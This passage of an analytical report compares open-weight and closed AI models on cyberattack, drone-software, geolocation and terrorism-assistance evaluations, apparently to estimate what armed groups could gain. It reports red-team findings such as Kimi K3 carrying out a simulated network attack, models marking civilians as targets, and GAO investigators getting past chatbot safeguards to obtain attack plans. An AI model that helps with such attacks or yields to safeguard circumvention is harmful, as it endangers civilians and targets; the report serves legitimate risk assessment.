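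An open model's lag keeps growing after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later Moonshot model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Raschka put it at 93 days by 3 December. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from November 2025, scored slightly below OpenAI's closed model o3, from April 2025, on Epoch AI's index of many tests. It was therefore about seven months behind when it came out, and a group still using it in December 2026 would be about 20 months behind.

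A lag in months also differs from a gap in points. The lag is the time since closed models passed the level that open models have now, while the gap compares open models with today's closed models. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for the first part of 2026 went with a gap of eight points on its index. The best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so at that pace eight points is nearly seven months of progress. If a closed model suddenly improves a great deal, the gap widens at once, but the lag of the open models already out does not change. A four-month lag therefore does not mean that open models will match today's best closed model in four months.

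### Estimates from 2026

The most detailed estimates come from one research organisation and two government bodies. Epoch AI collects its findings on general ability and particular skills in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and published its first comparison of open models with the frontier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the best Chinese models with the best American ones, which is close to comparing open models with closed ones because the strongest open models are Chinese.

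| Source | Published | Ability and open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General, best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
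| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release |

The Chinese company Z.ai makes the GLM models. CAISI named the closed models that performed similarly to GLM-5.2. The lags in the table for GLM-5.2 are the times from those models' release dates to its own release on 16 June 2026.

The gap has narrowed since 2024, though not steadily. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On cyber skills, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its 2026 figure is two or three months shorter. Epoch AI's longer cyber estimate in October used different tests on a different model, so it does not show that the gap has widened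 again.

### Why the estimates differ

According to results published by its developer, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models from two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any results, and two of the nine used questions that were not public. A developer can choose which results to publish and has an incentive to choose favorable ones.

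Training on similar material can also inflate scores. If the questions in a public test, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training text, the model can partly recall answers it is supposed to work out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two software tests that suggest how large this effect might be. On a well-known public test of fixing faults in programs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, a gap of six points. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, which involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a gap of 36 points. Recall may not explain the whole change, because the tasks differ.

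*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. The private figure is probably the better guide for an armed group, because the group's problems are unlikely to resemble published test questions.

Some tests have become too easy to show a difference at all. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on the three mathematics competitions that CAISI used, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. Neither result reveals which model would do better on harder problems. CAISI deals with this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, much as examiners do when pupils sit different papers:

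chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On an ability scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Those scores imply that DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. On tasks near the limit of what the best models can do, an eight-month lag can mean the difference between a useful tool and one that nearly always fails. The lag makes no difference on easy tasks, since both models solve them.

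The lag varies by skill, and there is no simple rule about which skills lag most. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber skills than on general ability, whereas Epoch AI's figures for later models suggest the opposite. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months on a measure of how long a task a model can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's general estimate.

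Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells closed models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, wrote for the company that the open model GLM-5.3 had cyber skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

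Test scores may make open models look better than they are at ordinary work. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, with one attempt at each and no human help. The best closed models did well on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis, but the open models struggled even with that. Eleven tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but job tasks like these are closer to an armed group's work than test questions are.

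### Kimi K3 and the simulated cyberattack

Kimi K3 shows how far a general score can differ from performance on a demanding task. Moonshot began offering the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Tunguz, a technology investor, says it has 2.8 trillion parameters. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before the weights were released and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

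In the main exercise, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model works alone, starting with a foothold in the network, until it finishes or reaches a limit on how much text it can process. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, reached step 11.

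The averages don't show how often each model completed the whole attack. Kimi K3 did so in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven. TechInformed points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialised knowledge. Getting from step 17 to step 28 is therefore harder than getting from step 6 to step 17. Kimi K3's single success still matters to an attacker who can keep trying, although a real target might notice the failures.

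Kimi K3 did even worse on a second test, in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. It never gained control of the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did in about half the cases. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not extend to well-defended networks.

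These results are hard to convert into a lag in months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, averaged 16 steps in an earlier round of the same exercise, which would put Kimi K3 five to six months behind. On Raschka's general index, the gap was only three months. Neither figure covers weapons-related tasks, on which Anthropic has tested open models separately. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

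The comparison also favours closed models because the testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, whereas the public gets versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The practical gap is therefore smaller than the scores suggest for someone whom a closed model would refuse, and the open model may be the better tool for them.

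### What one computer can run

Kimi K3 counts as available to anyone, but few people have the hardware to run it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, while a good gaming graphics card holds a few dozen gigabytes at most. Even CAISI, a government laboratory, rented data-centre chips to test DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. An armed group wanting to use the largest open models would have to rent such chips too, or buy access from a company that hosts the models.

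At the developers' advertised prices for rented access, one attempt at the 32-step exercise cost AISI about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Almost any organised group could afford that, but by renting it would lose the privacy of running the model on its own machine.

A group that runs the model itself faces a second, larger gap, between the frontier and what fits on one ordinary computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this gap at 6 to 12 months for models that fit on a single gaming card. Both small and large models have improved since, but Epoch AI's more recent scores suggest a roughly similar lag. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, one-eightieth as many as Kimi K3. A model of that size can run on a strong home computer after some compression. Epoch AI gave it a score of about 145, and the first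 closed model clearly above that level was o3, released about ten months earlier, in April 2025.

The ten-month lag is a rough estimate. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the Qwen model is 141 to 151, so the lag could be as short as a few months or longer than a year. Compression can also lower the quality of the answers. But the check provides no evidence that small models have fallen further behind since Epoch AI's original estimate. In early 2026, a group with one good computer could probably run a model comparable to the best closed models of the first half of 2025.

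### Falling costs and distillation

Catching up takes fewer resources than leading because developers learn from published research which methods work, and because better methods and chips reduce the computing needed to reach a given level. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 11 times as much computing as training Kimi K2.5, an open model that came within two points of it the following January. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. A large saving in computing would help explain how companies with far fewer chips stay within months of the frontier.

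Running costs matter more to the user. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could make about 45 attempts with the open model for each one with the closed model. Extra attempts help most when a model sometimes succeeds and the user can tell which answer is right, as with a program that either runs or fails. They help much less if each check means building something and testing it outdoors. Cheaper computing also narrows the second gap, because models that once needed a data centre have successors that run on home computers.

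Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and often the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into building the stronger model. Distillation can narrow both gaps, since companies can distil a closed model into a large open one and then a large open model into a small one.

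It is harder to say how much of the catching up is due to distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. GLM-5.2 came out less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5, which left little time to copy it. It also did much worse than either model on CAISI's unpublished software test, so any copying was incomplete. Outsiders can't easily settle such cases, because developers rarely publish their training data.

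Distillation may also leave gaps in what a model can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises it as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks. That would make sense if closed models refuse most requests for help with attacks, since a model distilled from them would then have few good answers to train on, and the same would apply to weapons. A distilled model could come close to the original on ordinary programming and still be much weaker at the tasks the original refuses, although skills learned from ordinary programming would carry over to some of them.

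### When should an open model match GPT-5.5?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Epoch AI's average of four months and CAISI's eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro are reasonable low and high estimates of the lag:

| Where the model runs | Low estimate | High estimate | Expected match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 4 months | 8 months | 23 August to 23 December 2026 |
| One gaming computer | 6 months | 12 months | 23 October 2026 to 23 April 2027 |

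The first window has almost closed, so it can now be checked. On the general index that Raschka used, Kimi K3 reached GPT-5.5's level on 27 July, almost four weeks before the window opened. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 was still two points short of GPT-5.5 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart. An open model therefore matched GPT-5.5 after three months on the general index, but none had done so on the cyber index after nearly six. Anyone who gives a single date for when open models will "catch up" needs to specify the measure.

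The calculation assumes that the next lag will resemble the previous ones. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Open developers could also decide to keep their best models closed, in which case comparable open models would not arrive on schedule. The starting date can be unclear too, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and companies may have stronger models for months before announcing them, time that a lag counted from public release leaves out.

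The window also ends when a suitable model exists, which may be some time before an armed group can use it. A programmer could get the model working in a weekend, but a rural insurgency might need a year. On the other hand, AISI thinks its tests slightly understated what the open models could do.

Measuring the lag in months is safer than counting model generations. Epoch AI's list shows that OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had followed it with 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by April 2026. An eight-month lag at the end of that period covers all four later releases, while a four-month lag covers only GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out seven weeks apart.

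## Tests of open models on drone software and on locating people

A lag measured on general or cyber tests is weak evidence of what an open model can do with a drone. Anthropic published the most direct public test of that on 10 September 2026, partly because it had caught people using its own models for such work. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies how AI models could be misused, had closed and open models write software for simulated attack drones and work out where people were from their photographs and posts.

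### The models and the set-up

The team tested four of Anthropic's own closed models: Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic ranks Sonnet 5 below its Opus and Mythos models in general ability. The Mythos models are usually the strongest, but Opus 5 beat both at guiding drones. The later Mythos 5.1 is well ahead of Opus 5 on nearly all the cyber tests Anthropic reports.

Kimi K3 was the only open model with a result on every task. The team published only one score for GLM-5.2, for locating people from their posts. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights seven weeks after the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5. Kimi K3 was therefore a recent model, so its scores give a rough upper limit for the open models that came before it.

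All the drone tests took place in simulation. Each model received a written brief and a simulated small drone, wrote flight software, and could revise it after seeing the result of each launch. A model had 12 launches, or 15 when dropping a payload, and the researchers repeated the exercise five to ten times in each setting. Conditions varied from launch to launch so that a model could not memorise a single scenario, but every model faced the same variations. The models had no internet access or human help.

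### Scores on drone software

| Task | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a vehicle, all nine settings | 1.6% | 0.7% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| Hitting a parked, easily seen vehicle | 15% | 5% | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| Hitting a vehicle moving at road speed | 1.6% | 0% | 47% | 20% | 17% |
| Dropping a payload within 5 metres of a fixed target | 83% | 92% | Nearly 100% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
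| Dropping a payload within 5 metres of a slowly moving target | 53% | Under half | 76% | 77% | 69% |

Each model made 540 launches in the vehicle task, 60 in each setting. Kimi K3's 1.6% amounts to about nine hits, nearly all of them on the parked vehicle, and Sonnet 5's 0.7% to about four. These are too few hits to tell which of the two is better. The overall averages are also low because they include settings in which the vehicle was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys, and no model could reliably hit it in those. The parked vehicle is a more informative test, and Kimi K3 did far worse on it than the best closed models.

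These percentages include launches that a model made while it was still working out its software, so they are not the hit rates of finished weapons. A model that wrote a good program on its tenth attempt would still score badly, and Kimi K3's final programs may have had a hit rate above 15%. Launches within one exercise also resemble each other because they use versions of the same software, and each setting had only five exercises, so luck could have changed the scores a good deal.

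Kimi K3 did much better at dropping payloads. It was nine points behind Sonnet 5 against a fixed target. Against a slowly moving one, it was clearly ahead of Sonnet 5 and 23 points behind Opus 5. When the target was camouflaged and zigzagging among obstacles, Kimi K3 almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded 53% of the time and Opus 5 44%. In gusty wind with a weaving target, only Opus 5 succeeded regularly, 28% of the time.

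A third task was to fly a planned route and stop at the destination. Kimi K3 did this competently when satellite navigation worked. In all four settings where the researchers disrupted satellite navigation, it ended well over a hundred metres from the destination, about as far off as Sonnet 5. The closed models also had trouble. Opus 5 got within five metres on about a third of its flights under the mildest disruption, and no model succeeded under the most severe.

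The gap between open and closed models varied across these tests. Opus 5's ratio of hits to misses on the parked vehicle was 80 to 20, against 15 to 85 for Kimi K3, so its odds of a hit were about 23 times as good. Its odds of dropping a payload close to a slowly moving target were less than three times as good as Kimi K3's.

The scores give only a rough minimum for how many months the open model lagged. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was far better than Kimi K3 at hitting the parked vehicle, so on that task the open model was at least about three months behind when its weights came out. The lag could have been much longer, but measuring it would require testing older closed models on the same task, and Anthropic published no such results.

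### Locating people from photographs and posts

The researchers tested how well models could work out where photographs were taken, using 6,000 pictures with known locations from a public collection. The models had only the images and their training to go on. In a separate test, the models used a restricted search tool and a week of each person's Twitter posts from 2010 to estimate where 1,697 people lived.

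| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs: placed within 1 km | Posts: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| GLM-5.2 | Not reported | Not reported | 31.0 km |

The share of photographs a model places within a kilometre is a better guide to military value than its median error, and on that measure Kimi K3 did about 70% as well as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's median error was ten times as large, at 385 km against 37 km, but an armed group trying to find someone would gain little from an answer that was wrong by either distance. Kimi K3 gave a fair number of good answers and many that were far off, and a user would have difficulty telling them apart.

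Anthropic had no human results for these photographs, so it compared the models with competitive players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where a street scene is. The median error was 151 km for the strongest players, roughly the top one in ten thousand, and 1,714 km for players in Gold, a lower division. Kimi K3's error was between the two. This is only a loose comparison because the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene, but it suggests that an open model is much better at locating photographs than most people a small group could ask.

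The gaps were narrower for posts. Always guessing New York would have given a median error of 727 km, so every model was getting a lot of information from the text. GLM-5.2, released in June, was only 11 km worse than the best closed model. The researchers also found no sign that the models had memorised this old, public collection.

A guess that is off by 20 or 30 km usually identifies the right metropolitan area and little else. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the people, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Most of those had named a place themselves, such as a street or a college building, and Anthropic attributed 23 of the 135 mostly to lucky guesses. The odds of finding one particular official this way are poor, but a group that would settle for any of a thousand soldiers who post online has better odds. Soldiers may be more careful than the people in the collection, who had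 chosen to attach locations to their posts. The researchers hid those locations from the models.

Anthropic thinks its restrictions on searching may have lowered the scores, and that freer searching could widen the gap between the best models and the rest. It also says these tests resemble monitoring people in large cities. They don't measure whether a model could locate a moving unit on a thinly populated battlefield in time for an attack.

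A third exercise used social media accounts from two fictional protest movements. The models had to decide which accounts belonged to the same person and which people would interest an investigator. Kimi K3 matched accounts about as well as the best closed models on the easy and medium cases, but fell behind on the hard ones, where the material was noisier and people had hidden their identities better. It did about as well as Opus 5 and Mythos 5 at judging who would interest an investigator.

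This exercise gives the clearest hint of what a small group might gain, which is time saved. An analyst would need two and a half hours just to read a typical case of about 37,000 words. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic did not publish a time for Kimi K3. The invented posts were also repetitive and somewhat unnatural, so real ones might be harder to match.

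### Where the open model falls away

Kimi K3 performed close to frontier models on most tasks when nobody was trying to stop it. It could fly a route with working navigation, drop a payload near a fixed target and match the accounts of careless people. It did much worse when the target hid or dodged, or when someone interfered with navigation. It was also far behind at hitting the parked vehicle, even without any resistance.

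Tasks that were easy for every model did not show the differences between them, as with the mathematics competitions that CAISI used. Resistance made many tasks hard enough that the best closed models could do them only sometimes and Kimi K3 could not do them. At the hardest settings the gap closed again because every model failed. An army that can hide its vehicles and jam navigation would therefore have been fairly safe from software written by any of these models working alone.

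A competent pilot can already drop something on a fixed target by hand, so a program that does so 83% of the time may add little to an armed group's abilities. Software that copes with jamming would be much more useful, because it would let a group attack places it cannot otherwise reach, but Kimi K3 failed every test with jamming. The results therefore only partly fit Fishman's argument about undefended targets.

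In locating people, by contrast, solving just the easy cases is useful. Many people are careless about what they post, and a small group may not have the patience to go through their posts. An open model handles the easy cases nearly as well as a closed one.

### An independent test with real drones

No other organisation appears to have published a repeat of Anthropic's tests. The closest is a civilian test from NAVER, a South Korean internet company. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models flew drones themselves instead of writing software in advance. The model received an instruction such as "go to the white car" and had to reach the object and report its arrival.

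In simulation, the four closed models succeeded in 46% to 64% of flights. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, succeeded in 39%. It is slightly smaller than the Qwen model that can run on a strong home computer after compression, so this result is relevant to what a group could use privately. Smaller versions succeeded in 21%, 6% and 0% of flights.

The results varied with difficulty in much the same way as Anthropic's. When the object was in view and stood still, the open model succeeded 60% of the time, slightly more often than Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5. When the object moved, the open model's success rate fell to 25%, while the closed models succeeded between 40% and 70% of the time. Movement alone was enough to produce this gap, since the targets were not trying to get away.

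Park and colleagues then flew five of the models on a small hobby drone:

| Model | Success in simulation | Success with a real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (closed) | 64% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 46% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 21% | 10% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B (open), as published | 0% | 0% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B after further training | 31% | 55% |

Only three models had any success without further training, and their success rates fell by roughly a third to a half between simulation and real hardware. Each model made only 20 real flights, with different targets from those in the simulation, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

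The last row shows that open models can become more capable than their scores as released indicate. A tiny open model that never succeeded in its published form beat the closed models in real flight after a corporate research team trained it for the task. Anthropic's tests did not measure this advantage of open weights, but few armed groups have such a team.

### A floor or a flattering simulation?

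Anthropic argues that readers should treat its scores as a minimum because the models worked alone, without the internet or a library of complete solutions. A motivated person would have both, could test on real equipment and could help correct the weaker models' mistakes. The researchers conclude that open models are close enough behind that "the gap should not be mistaken for safety".

Tests in simulation may overstate what the models can do, because software that works in a simulated world may fail outdoors, where parts break and the weather is less predictable. Anthropic accepts that nothing substitutes for testing on hardware. It says its simulated scenery made the vehicle task easier than real life in some ways and harder in others, so the test could have either overstated or understated the models' ability on that task.

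Another drone project gives the objection some support. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, the company Andon Labs tested 15 closed models on finding and following a person in an office. It split the job into five parts and compared each model with software its staff had written with AI help. The best model, Fable 5, matched or beat that software on four of the five parts in at least one simulated run, and on three on average. On a real drone, it followed the person better than the staff's software did. But it failed the task as a whole because it couldn't find its way between rooms, and at one point it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

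Human help does not guarantee success either. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes the months that reporter Matt Smith spent on a drone with help from four closed chatbots and several paid advisers. The software for following a target took a day. The physical drone took most of the remaining time, and it crashed at the end of its first autonomous flight. This is one beginner's experience, and a skilled builder might have avoided the crash, but it suggests that Anthropic measured the part of the job where models help most.

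Before these tests, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that generative AI cannot handle the novel situations that arise in war. The failures at the hardest settings are consistent with that view, although Opus 5 hit a moving vehicle in nearly half its launches while conditions kept changing. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* points out that a model controlling a drone in combat must either be small enough to run on board or depend on a link that the enemy can jam. This matters for models that fly the drone themselves, as in NAVER's test, but less for models that write the software beforehand, because they can run on a computer far from the fighting.

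Anthropic is probably right that its scores are a floor for the software a person could write with these models' help, but they are not a floor for how the resulting drone would perform in the field, because the losses on real hardware could outweigh the gains from human help. The misuse cases Anthropic disclosed in the same month do little to settle the matter. Anthropic says all but one involved models below the Fable and Mythos classes, so people evidently found weaker models worth using. But those weaker models include the Opus models, and Opus 5 had the best scores for hitting vehicles.

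### What the scores leave out

None of these scores measures uplift, because the tests did not include a comparison with people doing the same tasks without a model, such as pilots who fly the drone by hand. The scores are a lower bound on what someone with a model could do, since that person could also look up existing software, ask a friend who flies drones and practise outdoors, but someone without a model could get the same help.

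Holder's *DroneBench* gives a reason to think the baseline may be fairly high. In early 2026 Holder, an aerospace engineer, set Anthropic's models four simulated drone-control tasks and also solved them without the models' help, mostly in an hour or two each. Holder thinks the field is "not that hard" and that a sufficiently motivated attacker could have done the work in 2022. But a professional may underestimate how hard the work is for a beginner, and Holder expects models to be a real help to non-experts.

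Vals AI tested whether closed models and two newer open ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, would mark people and targets in drone and satellite images (*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, 2026). The models rarely refused, and their safeguards were weak. In the drone images, they often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. This would prevent an army that obeys the laws of war from using such a system as it stood, but might not deter a group that attacks civilians. Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models found their targets, so the results don't show that the newer open models are more capable.

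The largest gap in the evidence is about older open models. Anthropic tested open models less than three months old, and a group using one from 2025 would probably do worse. It may do much worse, since Holder's results show the success rate of Anthropic's models on the four tasks rising from about 20% to 60% in three months. The models that could run on one good computer in early 2026 were roughly comparable to the best closed models of early 2025, which came before that rise, so they would probably have failed most of Holder's tasks when working alone. This estimate will soon be out of date because open developers are catching up.

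## Tests of whether models help would-be attackers more than a web search does

Anthropic's drone simulations measured what models could do, but did not compare it with what people could do without them. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark from Adam Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, includes a comparison of that kind. It asks AI models for help with terrorism and compares their answers with web search results. In the first results, announced on 1 July in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), around a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a search would easily find.

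### Twenty-seven models, one question at a time

The benchmark covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, ranging from models small enough to run on a home computer to the largest their developers offer. Together they gave nearly 2,500 answers. Each test was a single question and answer, with no follow-up questions or further attempts after a refusal. The questions were all in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organisation has catalogued.

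The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they began by refusing but then supplied the content. If a third of all answers beat the search, then about three quarters of the answers that were not outright refusals did. The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third on some other subjects.

Tech Against Terrorism regards these figures as a minimum, because a real user could keep asking. That is a reasonable claim about what the models would write, but it is not evidence of what the user could then do.

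The overall figure is more reliable than the ranking of individual models. Each model gave about 90 answers, so its score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, and models in the middle of the ranking could easily change places in a second run. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The organisation concluded that openness did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones, but four closed models are too few to establish that.

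Two of the 27 models were altered versions of open models with their safeguards removed. These two do not explain the headline result, because even if all their answers had been useful, about 28% of the answers from the other 25 would still have been useful.

### What the search comparison measures

For comparison, software ran web searches equivalent to the request and collected what a competent person could have found in public sources in a similar time. The graders then judged how much the model's answer added to those results. This comparison meets the objection Kapoor and colleagues raised in 2024 to demonstrations of dangerous-looking answers.

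A model can pull together in a minute what might take someone days of reading. Because the benchmark limits search time, an answer that beats the search may contain only information that a patient reader would have found with more time. The benchmark therefore measures convenience as well as access to information, and convenience matters more to an impulsive lone attacker than to an organisation that plans for years.

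Web search is also a weak baseline for groups with expert advisers. An answer that is better than web search results might still add nothing to what an Iranian adviser can tell a Houthi engineer, but the benchmark grades the answer the same way regardless of who receives it.

The benchmark is also limited because it compares two pieces of text and doesn't measure what people achieve by using them. A clearer and more complete answer may lead to a better outcome, but researchers would have to test whether it does.

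### Who graded the answers

Tech Against Terrorism designed the benchmark, paid for it and graded the answers itself. It specialises in terrorists' use of the internet, so it is better placed than most AI companies to recognise what an attacker would find useful. It wants developers to test for terrorist misuse before release and offers to help them do so. The results would be more persuasive if an independent team regraded a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

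For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, the organisation also considered whether the answers were correct. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on these weapons that went beyond what was publicly available, and nine gave at least one that was accurate and specific enough to act on. A model needed only one such answer to be among the nine, so the count does not show how often a user would get one. The other six apparently gave no answer that an attacker could safely rely on.

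The argument that the answers are accurate is weaker on other subjects, where an answer could get a good grade for being specific and well organised. Some of those subjects, such as planning an attack, have no single right answer to check against.

### Four chatbots and a team of investigators

The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, tested fewer models but checked their answers more thoroughly. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly asked four closed chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, for help planning attacks. Each produced a plan in under 12 hours, according to findings released on 18 November. The investigators judged the plans feasible after doing their own research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

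The chatbots' safeguards reacted in every case, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

GAO found that the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours, and GAO thought the work would otherwise take weeks or months. The tests do not appear to have included anyone planning without a chatbot, so the time saved is an estimate. GAO notes that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience. Its investigators presumably knew what a workable plan should contain, but a beginner might accept a bad one.

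ABC News reports that GAO assigned each chatbot at random to one of two scenarios and ran each test once. All four attempts succeeded, which shows that these systems could produce such plans, but the tests don't measure how often an ordinary user would succeed. GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

How much a group gains from faster planning depends on what else is slowing it down. Suppose a cell needs eight weeks to plan an attack and then 20 weeks to find money, people and materials. A chatbot that finishes the plan in a day shortens the whole project by a little over a quarter. The saving is smaller if the cell can start gathering these while it is still planning. An insurgency that plans many operations a year might value the time more, because its planners could move straight on to the next one.

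GAO did not test open models. But most recent estimates put the best open models four to eight months behind the closed ones on general tests, so some open models should be about as capable by December 2026 as the chatbots GAO used in the spring.

### Why a refusal score says little about an open model

Tech Against Terrorism released a larger round of results in October 2026, covering more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 for safety, or if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

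This is a strict standard. A model that gave such an answer to one request in a hundred would have a 63% chance of failing after a hundred requests. That makes sense for a safety test, since an attacker may want only one answer. But the share of models that failed is not comparable with July's share of useful answers, and it does not mean that three in five models would help a terrorist much. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) also reports that the researchers found no evidence of extremist groups using the models they had tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

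In both rounds, models stripped of their safeguards complied with nearly every request. One of them was a small model from 2024 whose original version had scored 97 out of 100. That score would not apply to an altered copy that someone downloaded.

A hypothetical comparison shows how refusal scores can put two open models in the wrong order:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it answers as published | 5% | 80% |
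| Answers that are correct and useful | 60% | 10% |
| Useful help as published | 3% | 8% |
| Useful help with no refusals | 60% | 10% |

As published, Model A gives less useful help than Model B, so it looks safer. Without safeguards, it gives six times as much as Model B because it contains more knowledge. Real models may lose some quality when people remove their safeguards, so the 60% figure could be too high, but the loss would have to be very large for Model A to give less help than Model B.

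Refusals still matter when people use an open model as published, either because they don't know how to alter it or because they use a company-hosted version. But Tech Against Terrorism itself warns against treating a refusal rate as a safety rating, because the severity of the help a model gives matters more than how often it refuses.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

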